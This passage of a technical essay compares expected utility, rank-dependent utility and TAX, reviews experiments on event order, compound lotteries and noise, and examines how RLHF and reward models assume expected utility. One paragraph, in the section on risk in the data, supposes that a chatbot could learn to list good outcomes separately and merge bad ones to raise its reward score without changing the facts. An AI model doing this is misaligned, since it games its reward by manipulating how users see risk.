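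In the coin-and-die ticket, the prize that ends the game early is the worst one, but here it lies between the other two, and its rank changes from stage to stage. *Order indifference and rank-dependent probabilities* (1993), also by Segal, covers both cases for known probabilities. If people don't care about order when the early exit pays nothing, and don't care whether a one-stage lottery is resolved early or late, their preferences follow rank-dependent utility, given some technical axioms. If they don't care about order whatever the early exit pays, the weighting function must be symmetric, so that w(p) and w(1 − p) add up to 1. A still more general form of indifference to order leads to expected utility.

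For lotteries with any number of outcomes, Luce (1998) proved in *Coalescing, Event Commutativity, and Theories of Utility* that rank-dependent utility follows from three main properties:

- Coalescing.
- Status-quo event commutativity, which is event commutativity when y is no change from the present.
- Rank-dependent additivity. As long as the outcomes keep their order from best to worst, each branch makes a separate contribution to the lottery's value, and the contributions add up.

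Rank-dependent utility implies all three properties, so a systematic failure of any one is enough to reject the theory. Conversely, anyone whose preferences have all three must follow rank-dependent utility, provided that those preferences also meet some less controversial conditions on two-outcome gambles and that utilities and weights vary continuously.

If coalescing fails, as the experiments on splitting suggest, expected utility and rank-dependent utility are both wrong, but TAX and gains decomposition could still be right. If event commutativity failed among people who work backwards, TAX and gains decomposition would be wrong too, because with two outcomes they also reduce to a weighted average. For example, standard TAX gives heads a weight of 0.333 and a six a weight of 0.163, so the product is 0.054 in either order. A failure of rank-dependent additivity would also rule out all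 four theories, because in each the branches contribute separately once their probabilities and ranks are fixed.

Tests of event commutativity therefore can't decide between rank-dependent utility and TAX. They test an assumption that the two theories share.

### Experiments on order

*An Experimental Test of Event Commutativity in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Chung, von Winterfeldt and Luce, 1994) cites two earlier tests, by Ronen in 1973 and by Brothers in a 1990 dissertation, and describes the results as mixed. Brothers found some evidence that order doesn't matter to people when the experimenter uses choices to find out what each gamble is worth.

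Experimenters usually test event commutativity by comparing certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a person finds as good as each gamble. They can ask for the amount directly (a judged certainty equivalent) or infer it from a series of choices (a choice-based certainty equivalent), as Tversky and Kahneman did in 1992.

People can rank two gambles one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. In a standard experiment, one gamble offers a small chance of a large prize and the other a large chance of a modest prize, with the same expected value. Luce reports that between a third and a half of participants choose the gamble with the likelier prize but state a considerably higher price for the other. Someone might therefore state different prices for two gambles that differ only in the order of their chance events, yet be indifferent when choosing between them.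 Luce thought that stated prices might need a separate theory.

Chung and colleagues adapted the choice procedure from Brothers's third experiment. They gave students 24 gambles framed as a dispute over a car accident, in which the student could sue or settle. A computer used each student's choices to find the settlement she valued as much as going to court. Of the 25 students, 22 gave answers that supported event commutativity. The other three violated it in ways similar to those seen in the earlier studies.

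This is the best direct evidence that order does not matter, but the sample is small. If 22 of 25 students satisfy the property, the true share among similar students could plausibly be from about 69% to 97%. Support here means that the experimenters found no clear difference between the two orders, and their procedure could have missed a difference of a few dollars.

The results differ when people choose directly between orders. In *The same but different* (2001), Budescu and Fischer gave 40 people 30 pairs of gambles. The gambles in each pair had the same outcomes and overall probabilities, but differed in features such as the number of stages and the order of the probabilities. The half of participants who saw gains preferred the stage with the highest probability to come first and the one with the lowest to come last, while the half who saw losses preferred the opposite order.

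Suppose that a person wins $100 if two events both occur, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 10% chance. If the likely event comes first, she can still win after the first stage 90% of the time. Now suppose that she loses $100 if both events occur. If the unlikely event comes first, 90% of the time she can no longer lose after the first stage. In both cases, the preferred order makes good news more likely at the first stage. The reasons participants gave fit this interpretation, since hope and stress were among the most frequent, along with fun, simplicity and time.

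If people work backwards, the two orders always have the same value, so no choice of u or W can represent these preferences. Luce conceded that the theories leave out time, although any real sequence of events takes time, and he called this a clear failing.

The two experiments may still be compatible. Budescu and Fischer's participants had to pick one gamble from each pair, so a very slight preference for one order could decide the choice. That preference might not show up in a settlement worth many times as much. If so, people are not exactly indifferent to the order of events, as event commutativity requires, but the order barely changes what a gamble is worth to them. An experiment could check this by asking people how much they would pay to change the order.

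Brothers also tested a general form of the swap with the sure $40. His data did not support it, as expected if people have an asymmetric weighting function.

### Do people reduce compound lotteries?

Many experiments have compared two-stage lotteries with their one-stage equivalents, and most find that people value them differently. *The same but different* cites earlier research in which most people preferred a prize that depended on several likely events to a simple lottery with the same overall chance of winning. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* reports a test with simple lotteries, two-stage lotteries and their one-stage equivalents. The choices violated reduction, the principle that a two-stage lottery should be valued the same as its one-stage equivalent. A version of rank-dependent utility that treats simple and compound risks differently fitted the choices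 better than expected utility did.

In experiments like this one, experimenters often pay for one decision drawn at random from many, which saves money and keeps every choice meaningful. But the draw adds another stage of chance to every lottery, and some apparent violations could come from how people respond to this extra stage.

We would expect people who work backwards through a compound lottery with a curved weighting function not to reduce it to a simple one, but the standard parameters predict the wrong preference when the events are likely. Two events with a 90% chance each give an overall chance of 81%. Weighting each stage separately gives 0.712 × 0.712, or 0.507, while weighting the overall chance gives 0.616. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer the simple lottery, whereas the earlier research found a preference for the compound one. People may overestimate the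 chance that two likely events both happen. Budescu and Fischer distinguish such misunderstandings from attitudes towards the way chance operates, such as enjoying a game with more stages.

Other researchers have asked whether failures of reduction explain ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets with unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. One explanation is that they see the second urn as a compound lottery, in which chance first determines the mixture and then the ball, and don't reduce it to an even bet.

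In a 2007 experiment, Halevy found a close link between reducing compound lotteries and being neutral towards ambiguity. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found a weaker link in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk*. How a person treats unknown probabilities may therefore only roughly predict whether she reduces compound lotteries.

*Using eye-tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries* (Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara, 2024), however, found support for reduction in both people's eye movements and a new test based on valuations. The study recorded the order in which people looked at the parts of a compound lottery. Someone who reduces the lottery needs to combine probabilities across the stages, while someone who works backwards can first value each inner lottery by itself. This working paper doesn't outweigh the studies that found violations, but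 it makes it less likely that people use the same method for every compound lottery.

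## Are the violations preferences or errors?

Random error explains some violations, but most of the main ones remain when experimenters repeat each problem and allow for mistakes. The common ratio effect is the most disputed of these. Consistent mistakes are harder to identify, because someone who gives the same answer every time may either prefer it or be repeating a mistake.

People often change their answers when they face the same choice twice. Birnbaum describes an experiment in which people made 31 choices, did another task for about ten minutes, and then made the same choices again. Two of the choices made up the small-prize Allais problem. In the choice between a 20% chance of $40 and a 10% chance of $98, 31% of people gave a different answer the second time, and 20% did in the other choice. If people change their answers this often, some will also give different answers to two problems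 that expected utility treats as equivalent, even if their preferences fit expected utility.

### How noise can look like a common ratio effect

Random mistakes might seem harmless, since they could produce the Allais pattern and its reverse equally often. But this only holds if mistakes are equally likely in both problems. Suppose that a person works out expected utilities correctly, but chooses with the same logistic randomness as a judge in the Bradley–Terry model:

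P(safe option) = σ(EU(safe) − EU(risky))

If the safe option's expected utility is 0.8 higher than the other option's, she chooses it 69% of the time. The experimenter then divides all the chances of winning by four. With u(0) set to zero, this also divides both expected utilities by four, so the difference falls to 0.2 and she chooses the safe option only 55% of the time.

If her two answers are independent, she shows the Allais pattern with probability 0.69 × 0.45, or 31%, and the reverse pattern with probability 0.31 × 0.55, or 17%. A split of 31 to 17 among 100 such people is just large enough to be statistically significant, so the experiment would show a common ratio effect by the usual criterion, even though everyone in it is a noisy expected utility maximiser.

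This kind of noise weakens a preference but does not reverse it. If someone prefers the safe option, a quarter of its lead is still positive, so they still choose it more than half the time. People who prefer the risky option choose the safe one at least as often as before. Whatever the mix of people, this noise could not lower the share choosing the safe option from 80% to less than 40%, so it could not have produced the fall from 80% to 35% in the 1979 experiment.

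Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore propose a stricter test, which counts a common ratio effect only if the majority switches from the safe option to the risky one. Of the 143 designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, 41% show the effect on this test and 7% show its reverse, compared with 59% and 10.5% on the usual criterion. Noise could explain many of the results that the stricter test excludes, although some may be real effects too small to change the majority.

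The logistic example adds noise to the total value of each lottery. In Gul and Pesendorfer's random expected utility model, the noise is instead in the utilities of the prizes. These vary from moment to moment, but the person calculates correctly with the utilities she has at the time. Dividing the probabilities by four then shrinks the noise and the average difference in value between the lotteries by the same factor, so she chooses the safe option equally often in both problems. Under this model, even a fall from 69% to 55% violates expected utility.

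Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer the second model because noise in the total value has odd consequences. In one example, a sure $10 has a utility of 8, a 90% chance of $30 has an expected utility of 10.8, and noise changes each value by at most 1, so the person never takes the $10. If the experimenter divides both probabilities by four, the gap shrinks from 2.8 to 0.7 and she chooses the $10 option 21% of the time. Researchers can't tell from one pair of choices which kind of noise people have.

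### Asking for values instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking people to value lotteries. To see how this works, take a top prize of $30 and two questions:

- What sure amount, m₁, is as good as an 80% chance of $30?
- For what amount, m₂, is a 25% chance of m₂ as good as a 20% chance of $30?

Suppose a person values m₁ dollars for certain as much as an 80% chance of $30, and a 25% chance of m₂ dollars as much as a 20% chance of $30. Under expected utility, u(m₁) = 0.8u(30) and 0.25u(m₂) = 0.20u(30), so the two amounts are equal. Someone with a square-root utility function would give $19.20 both times. Someone who follows prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters would give about $17 for the first and $26.50 for the second. Random mistakes should not hide a difference that large between the two theories'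 predictions.

In an online experiment with about 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found that the second amount was not systematically higher. Individuals differed a lot, and those whose valuations showed a common ratio preference were more likely to show the effect when choosing. The researchers concluded that people in general do not have this preference and that noise could have produced much of the earlier evidence.

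Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that valuations are also sensitive to assumptions about noise. Suppose that the square-root person misjudges the value of each lottery by half a unit of utility, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Her average answer to the first question is $19.45. In the second question, she has only a 25% chance of receiving the amount she states, so the same misjudgement changes the utility of that amount by four times as much. Her average answer is then $23.20, which makes her appear to have a common ratio preference when she has none.

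The bias in this example creates the effect that McGranaghan and colleagues failed to find, so it cannot explain their result. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that an expected utility maximiser could give any pair of average valuations under other patterns of noise. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing averages can mislead, and also count how often each person's first amount exceeds the second. This count avoids the bias in the example, but it can fail if the errors in a person's two answers are related in certain ways.

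The prizes and probabilities in the experiment may matter more. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their stricter test to the same participants' choices, they found the common ratio effect and its reverse equally often, at 10% each. Earlier experimenters had mostly used a narrow range of problems in which the effect is likely. Even prospect theory predicts no effect for many other problems, such as the earlier example in which the middle prize was half the top prize. The results are strong evidence against a common ratio preference that holds for all prizes and probabilities, but weaker evidence that noise caused the switch in problems like the 1979 one.

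### Estimating error by repeating the question

Birnbaum and his collaborators use a different method, called the true-and-error model. It assumes that each person has a true preference in each problem during one part of an experiment, but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose that a share p of people truly prefer the safe option and that everyone makes a mistake with probability e, which is below one half. If they all answer twice, then

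P(safe both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(risky both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

P(different answers) = 2e(1 − e)

The last formula does not contain p, so we can calculate the error rate from the rate of changed answers without assuming anything about what people prefer. The 31% and 20% in Birnbaum's experiment imply error rates of about 19% and 11%.

A test of independence needs two problems, and the model estimates how many people truly have each of the four possible patterns of answers. Expected utility requires that nobody truly has the Allais pattern or its reverse. *Testing Independence Conditions in the Presence of Errors and Splitting Effects* (Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider, 2010) uses an invented example to show why repetition is necessary. Of 100 people, 23 show the Allais pattern and 11 show the reverse. Expected utility fits these numbers perfectly if the error rate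 is 10% in one problem and 30% in the other. But the numbers fit equally well if the error rate is 15% in both problems and 17% of people truly have the Allais pattern. Repeating both problems shows which error rates are right.

In their experiment, 54 students at the University of Kiel each made 176 choices, with every test repeated four times, and played one choice for real money. The experimenters presented every problem both in the usual merged form and with the branches split to match. The table gives the estimated share of people who truly had each violating pattern, after the model removed random error.

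| Problem | Allais pattern, merged | Reverse pattern, merged | Allais pattern, split | Reverse pattern, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence 1 | 30% | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Common consequence 2 | 10% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Common consequence 3 | 16% | 21% | 0% | 24% |
| Common consequence 4 | 29% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Common ratio 1 | 64% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| Common ratio 2 | 20% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

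In the merged form, error cannot explain the violations in any of the six problems. In the split form, the violations in the fourth common consequence problem and the second common ratio problem are no longer statistically significant, and two other problems show the reverse pattern.

The largest effect comes from a choice between €23 for sure and a 50% chance of €46, followed by a choice between a 2% chance of €23 and a 1% chance of €46. Nearly two thirds of the students truly switched from the safe option to the risky one, and nearly half did so even in the split form. This result comes from a small sample and a single pair of choices, with probabilities scaled down by a factor of fifty, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that noise alone produces the common ratio effect.

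Splitting can also change true preferences. Birnbaum and colleagues compared the merged and split forms of 14 choices and found true changes of preference in nine. In the largest, 40% of students truly preferred the safer lottery in the merged form and the riskier one in the split form. In another problem, both lotteries offered the same top prize with the same probability, and the experimenters lowered it from €60 to €33. Under rank-dependent utility, this should not affect the choice, but an estimated 52% truly switched from the riskier lottery to the safer one, compared with none when the lotteries had matching split branches.

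Other work gives error a larger role. The economist John Hey suggested in 1995 that expected utility plus the right kind of noise might explain the experiments better than more complicated theories. In a 2007 study cited by Birnbaum and colleagues, Schmidt and Neugebauer counted only problems in which a person had chosen the same option three times in a row, and violations of independence became much rarer. However, this method may also discard real violations. People repeat a choice most reliably when they strongly prefer one option, and a strong preference is also less likely to change between the two problems used to test independence.

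### Do people truly choose dominated lotteries?

Violations of stochastic dominance are easier to separate from noise. Under expected utility, everyone truly prefers the dominant lottery, whatever their utility function, so most people should choose it unless they err more than half the time. Kellen and colleagues calculate that if 50 people each have at most a 50% chance of choosing a lottery, the probability that 37 or more choose it is at most 0.0005. In Birnbaum and Navarrete's experiment, 73 of 100 students chose the dominated lottery in the $96 problem.

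This argument doesn't show how many individuals truly violate dominance. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, explain the difficulty with two imaginary people who each face two dominance problems in 20 rounds:

| | Worse lottery both times | Worse lottery once | Better lottery both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 rounds | 9 rounds | 9 rounds |
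| Joe | 4 rounds | 4 rounds | 12 rounds |

Jane chooses the worse lottery in 33% of her choices and Joe in 30% of his. But Jane contradicts herself so often that her error rate must be about 34%, and at that rate she would accidentally choose the worse lottery twice in the same round in about two rounds. Joe's error rate is only 11%, so accidents would explain only about 0.25 such rounds. The model implies that Joe truly preferred the worse lottery in some rounds, while Jane may never have done so.

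Birnbaum and Bahra ran two such studies with 102 undergraduates, most of whom completed at least ten rounds over two sessions a week apart. The median student chose the worse lottery 69% of the time. After allowing for error, Birnbaum and Bahra estimated that 86 students truly preferred it in at least some rounds and 39 preferred it in every round. The median error rate was 17%.

Birnbaum and Bahra also tested restricted branch independence, using urns with three equally likely tickets. In one problem, both urns had a ticket for the same prize. The riskier urn's other tickets were for $5 and $95, and the safer urn's were for $30 and $35. The median student chose the riskier urn 24% of the time when the shared prize was $2 and 94% of the time when it was $98. Of the 102 students, 90 switched more often in this direction than in the direction that cumulative prospect theory predicts with its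 usual weighting function, and 4 did the opposite. The only people they found who fitted that theory also fitted expected utility.

These estimates depend on a true preference lasting for a whole round. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober instead propose that people draw a fresh preference from a mixture every time they choose. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that this makes a person's answers independent of each other, whereas in the true-and-error model only the errors are. If Joe's answers were independent, he would choose the worse lottery twice in 9% of rounds (0.3 × 0.3), but he does so in 20%.

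Birnbaum and Bahra could make this comparison for real students whose true preferences seemed to vary between rounds. In 34 cases, the student chose the worse lottery both times more often than independence implies, and in 12 cases less often. This supports the true-and-error model, although the model fitted the answers of 7 of the 102 students poorly. The simple version of the model also gives everyone the same error rate in a problem, whichever option they truly prefer. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) uses a version with two error rates for each problem.

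### Preferences or consistent mistakes?

You cannot detect a mistake that someone makes every time by repeating a question. In the true-and-error model, a "true preference" is the answer that a person would give without random error. If someone consistently misjudges a lottery because it is hard to evaluate, her answer counts as a true preference, even if she would not endorse it.

The economist Ryan Oprea tested this possibility in 2024 by removing the risk from lotteries while keeping them difficult to value. A lottery might pay the contents of one box drawn at random from 100, of which 10 contain $25 and the rest are empty. Its "mirror" pays the average contents of all the boxes, which is always $2.50. A mirror involves no chance, so no attitude to risk can justify valuing it at anything else. But Oprea's participants tended to overvalue mirrors when few boxes were full and undervalue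 them when most were, as people do with lotteries. He also found apparent loss aversion in mirrors that could not lose anyone money. People who made these mistakes with mirrors tended to show the same patterns with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes comes from complexity rather than preferences about risk.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and colleagues (2025) reanalysed his data and argued that many participants had misunderstood the task. Most had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Among those who answered them all correctly, typical valuations of mirrors were close to the correct amounts, while valuations of lotteries still showed the usual patterns.

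Confused answers can look like probability weighting. A person who answers at random on a list of amounts from $0 to $25 will average about $12.50, which is far too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too low for one worth $22.50. However, excluding everyone who struggled with the questions also removes the people for whom complexity matters most. Data from the remaining participants can show that risk attitudes exist even among people who don't find the questions difficult, but not how much of the average person's behaviour those attitudes explain.

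Related work by Enke and Graeber (2023) measures what they call cognitive uncertainty, which is how unsure people are that their own valuation is right. Less certain people respond less to changes in probability. One explanation is that they shrink their answers towards a middling default when they do not know how to use a probability. If the default is an equal share for every branch, the weights have the same form as in DFTe, the sampling model in which people sometimes forget the probabilities. With linear utility, and with 60% of the weight following the stated probabilities and 40% shared equally, the lotteries have these values:

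| Choice | Safer or better lottery | Riskier or worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,720 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 or 20% chance of 4,000 | 1,050 | 1,280 |
| 2,400 for sure or the three-branch lottery from 1979 | 2,400 | 2,099 |
| 34% chance of 2,400 or 33% chance of 2,500 | 970 | 995 |
| The $96 dominance problem, original form | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| The $96 dominance problem, fully split | 74.4 | 73.4 |

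Unlike logistic noise, shrinking towards a default can reverse a preference. It produces the Allais pattern in both 1979 problems, and it leads people to choose the dominated lottery until the experimenter fully splits the branches. A person who calculated this way would give the same answers each time, so these violations can remain after correcting for random error and still be mistakes.

The case for calling the violations mistakes is strongest for dominance, because it is hard to think of a reason to want the worse lottery, and fully splitting the branches prevents most such choices. Practice alone helps much less. Among Birnbaum and Bahra's students who completed at least ten rounds, the violation rate fell only from 69% in the first two rounds to 60% in the ninth and tenth. Mirrors of the $96 lotteries, one paying $87.70 and the other $87.30, would directly test whether difficulty explains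 the violation. If it does, many people should choose the $87.30.

Shrinking towards equal shares, like DFTe, cannot explain the violations of restricted branch independence. Therefore, neither random error nor this simple account of difficulty explains the switch from 24% to 94%.

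## Where does preference learning assume expected utility?

Preference learning assumes expected utility when developers train a system to earn the highest average score. The comparisons people make before that step usually involve no risk, because someone choosing between two answers can read both in full. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) accordingly treats a preference between two answers as a preference between two lotteries that each give one answer with certainty.

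Choices between sure things can't show whether people follow expected utility. In expected utility, rank-dependent utility and TAX, a sure outcome x has the value u(x), because its single branch gets all the weight. All three theories therefore fit any consistent ranking of finished answers equally well. Two finished answers have no probabilities to mix, split or reorder, so comparisons between them can't test independence, coalescing or event commutativity, however many we collect.

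### What averaging the scores assumes

A policy is a lottery over answers, and training ranks these lotteries by their average score, apart from a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this approach to optimal control, where engineers can state a definite goal, such as using as little energy as possible. When the score comes from people's choices instead, we need a separate argument that those people want a higher average.

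Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and B to answer C 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model puts A about one point above B and B about two points above C, so the scores are about 3, 2 and 0. An even chance of A or C has an average score of 1.5, so training would favour always giving B over this mixture. But nobody asked people to compare B with the mixture. Someone with utilities of 3, 1 and 0 ranks the three answers the same way but would choose the mixture, because its expected utility is 1.5 and B's is 1.

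For example, the question might be about medicine, where answer A gives the right dose, B gives a wrong dose in clear prose, and C gives the same wrong dose with spelling mistakes. Readers notice the spelling mistakes but often miss the wrong dose, so B beats C more consistently than A beats B. Someone who knows the right dose would still care more about the difference between A and B than between B and C. If her utilities for A, B and C were 3, 1 and 0, she would give up B for a gamble between A and C whenever the chance of A was above one third. According to the scores, the chance would have to be above two thirds.

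Even the right utilities would not be enough, because averaging them also requires independence. Suppose that a person's utilities for A, B and C really are 3, 2 and 0, but she weights probabilities with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 function. She prefers B for sure to a gamble between A and C until the chance of A reaches about 86%, whereas expected utility predicts that she would switch at 67%. Raising B's score to 2.6 would predict this choice correctly. But if she instead has a 25% chance of B, with C otherwise, she would trade it for an 11% chance of A, whereas the new score predicts that she would need about 22%. No single score for B fits both choices, which is the common ratio effect again, with answers in place of money.

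If the system can learn to give A every time, the gaps between scores don't matter, because A has both the highest score and the highest utility. They matter when training has to compromise, for example because of the penalty. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard solution with this penalty, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). If the starting policy gives A, B and C equally often and β = 1, scores of 3, 2 and 0 lead to a policy that gives A 71% of the time and B 26%. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 would lead to 84% and 11%.

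Another reason is that developers train one system for all prompts, and a change that improves some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons while they trained a system with direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts the loss was higher at the end than at the start. Averaging scores over prompts favors a change when its total gains exceed its total losses, so the sizes of the score gaps matter. Whitfill and Slocum prove that an algorithm given only which answer people preferred cannot always find the system the developer would like best.

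### What the score gaps measure

The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects only how consistently people choose, so it can misstate how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, and if people choose it equally often, the model gives both improvements the same value.

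The opposite error occurs when people overlook an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce a split near 50–50, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as small gaps. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice are instead

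default tendency + attention × difference in reward

where attention can vary from one comparison to the next.

Uneven attention can even cause the fitted scores to rank answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, answer X is truly better than Y, which is better than Z. People choose X over Y 60% of the time, X over Z 60% of the time, and Y over Z 88% of the time because the difference between Y and Z is easy to see. The majority chooses the better answer in every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z. Y comes first because it wins 64% of its comparisons overall, while X wins 60%.

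Other measurements, such as response time, can reveal the size of a difference when choices don't. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is simpler than judging answers, where people may take longer just because the text is long.

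Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure importance directly by asking five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 amounts. A system trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a system trained only on choices. The labellers never had to pay, and the test favoured the first system because it was trained and tested on the same kind of data. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that choices leave out something people can report.

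Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough of this data, maximising the average reward always finds the preferred system. However, their proof assumes that utility rises in proportion to money and that the developer's preferences between systems satisfy independence. The amount someone would pay for a guaranteed improvement doesn't show how much risk she would take to get it. To find that out, one could ask her what chance of getting A, with C otherwise, is as good as getting B for sure. The person with the 1992 weighting function would answer 86%, but that answer would wrongly predict her choice when B has only a 25% chance.

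### Rewards on outcomes and rewards on descriptions

Whether a trained system has to follow expected utility depends on what developers assign rewards to. Suppose a program chooses between lotteries for money and receives a reward r(x) for each final amount x. Its average reward for a lottery is the lottery's expected utility, with r in place of u. A program that maximises this average cannot show the Allais pattern, whatever comparisons developers used to fit r. It also assigns a lottery the same value however someone describes it.

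When a chatbot gives advice about the same lotteries, by contrast, people compare texts such as "take the 100 million for certain" and "take the 10% chance of 500 million", and the reward model scores each text. Allais's two problems are then two prompts with two answers each. The reward model can score the certain 100 million higher in the first problem and the 10% chance of 500 million higher in the second without contradiction. A chatbot that maximises its average score will then recommend the Allais pattern.

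A reward model can score two descriptions of the same lottery differently. The same chatbot could therefore recommend the dominated lottery in the $96 problem and switch to the better one when the problem lists the branches in fully split form. Training still averages scores over the texts that the chatbot might produce, but the probabilities mentioned inside a text are part of what the reward model scores and aren't used as weights in that average.

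### Where risk enters the data

Some comparisons do involve risk. A robot's actions can have random results, such as when a grip that usually holds a cup lets it slip. An answer can recommend a risky course, such as an operation or an investment, so the text describes a lottery. In many experiments, people compare trajectory segments, short clips of a system at work. A clip shows only the outcome that occurred, so the comparison involves risk only if people judge the decision as well as its result.

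Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two models of how people judge such clips. Earlier researchers had nearly all assumed that people respond to the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within a clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(partial return of clip 1 − partial return of clip 2)

Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

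regret = sum over the steps of [V*(state) − Q*(state, action)]

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

V* is the average future reward if the system acts as well as possible from that state. Q* is the average future reward if it first takes the action in the clip and then acts as well as possible.

To see the difference, take a ticket that costs $8 and has a 5% chance of paying $100, so that buying it loses $3 on average. If the reward is the amount of money gained, the clips compare as follows:

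| Clip | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket and wins | 92 | 3 |
| Buys the ticket and loses | −8 | 3 |
| Does not buy | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer buying a lottery ticket that wins to not buying one, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer not buying, whether or not the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the experimenter asks.

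The regret model assumes that people compare options by expected utility, since V* and Q* are averages over chance. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, so she would think it better to buy a ticket with those odds for $8 than to pass it up, even though it pays only $5 on average. A program that used the regret model to interpret her choices would infer the wrong preferences.

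In theory, the regret model has an advantage over the partial-return model. Knox and colleagues prove that if people's choices follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They show that the partial-return model lacks this guarantee in several situations, including when people choose without error. Someone who always chose A over B and B over C would reveal her ranking but not how much she prefers each option to the next, and the best policy can depend on that when actions have random results.

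Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from people who watched clips of a simple grid-based game. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial return model did, and it led to policies that suited people better. But the game involved no chance, so the result is little evidence about risk. In such a game, the regret model does better because it considers the state in which a clip ends. In one of their illustrations, one clip stops while a car is speeding towards a wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has a higher partial return because the car has lost nothing yet, but the second has less regret.

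The choice between the two models became less important as RLHF spread from control tasks to language models. The models make identical predictions when two clips begin in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, and Gao and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single action. The choice matters again when people judge unfinished work, or when a system acts in the world and chance affects the outcome.

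Texts that describe risks raise another problem, because the writer must choose how to list the outcomes. A chatbot might say that a house purchase carries a 10% chance of losing the deposit, or it might split this into a 5% chance because the survey goes badly and a 5% chance because the loan falls through. If people respond as they did to split lotteries, the second version will make the purchase look worse. A system trained on their judgements could learn to list good outcomes separately and merge bad ones, raising its score without changing the facts. The splitting experiments used lotteries for money, so the size of this effect in ordinary advice is uncertain.

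### Do preferences between answers form cycles?

Comparisons of fixed texts can test transitivity, though not independence. If A beats B and B beats C, any model with one score per answer implies that A beats C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that this also holds for more elaborate reward models that combine several scores into one. Bradley–Terry makes the stronger prediction that the log odds of A beating C equal the log odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. If A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0, those log odds are 1 and 2, which sum to 3, so A should beat C 95% of the time.

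Data can contain a cycle even if nobody has cyclic preferences. Suppose a person ranks three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although each ranking is transitive. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) therefore tests for mixtures of transitive rankings separately from transitivity in the majority of choices. Pooling people with different rankings can produce a cycle in the same way, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can then represent the pooled preferences.

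Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three early models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, whose vote shares violate even the weakest form of transitivity. Still, one model in the data beats every other model by a majority. Such a cycle in raw vote shares is weak evidence, because with enough models and few votes on some pairs, a few cycles will appear by chance.

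Xing tested for cycles beyond what chance would produce, using 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models. The test splits the log odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise, and chance would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time. But no single cycle of three models stood out, and when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5% level.

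Log odds can have a cyclic part even when the majorities do not form a cycle. In the example with X, Y and Z, every majority is consistent, but the log odds do not add up. Xing's result is therefore better evidence that Bradley–Terry scores get some percentages slightly wrong than that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Arena votes give only modest support to the claim by Gao and colleagues that intransitive preferences are something "we frequently see in practice". However, votes on models average over many prompts, which could hide cycles among the answers to a single prompt.

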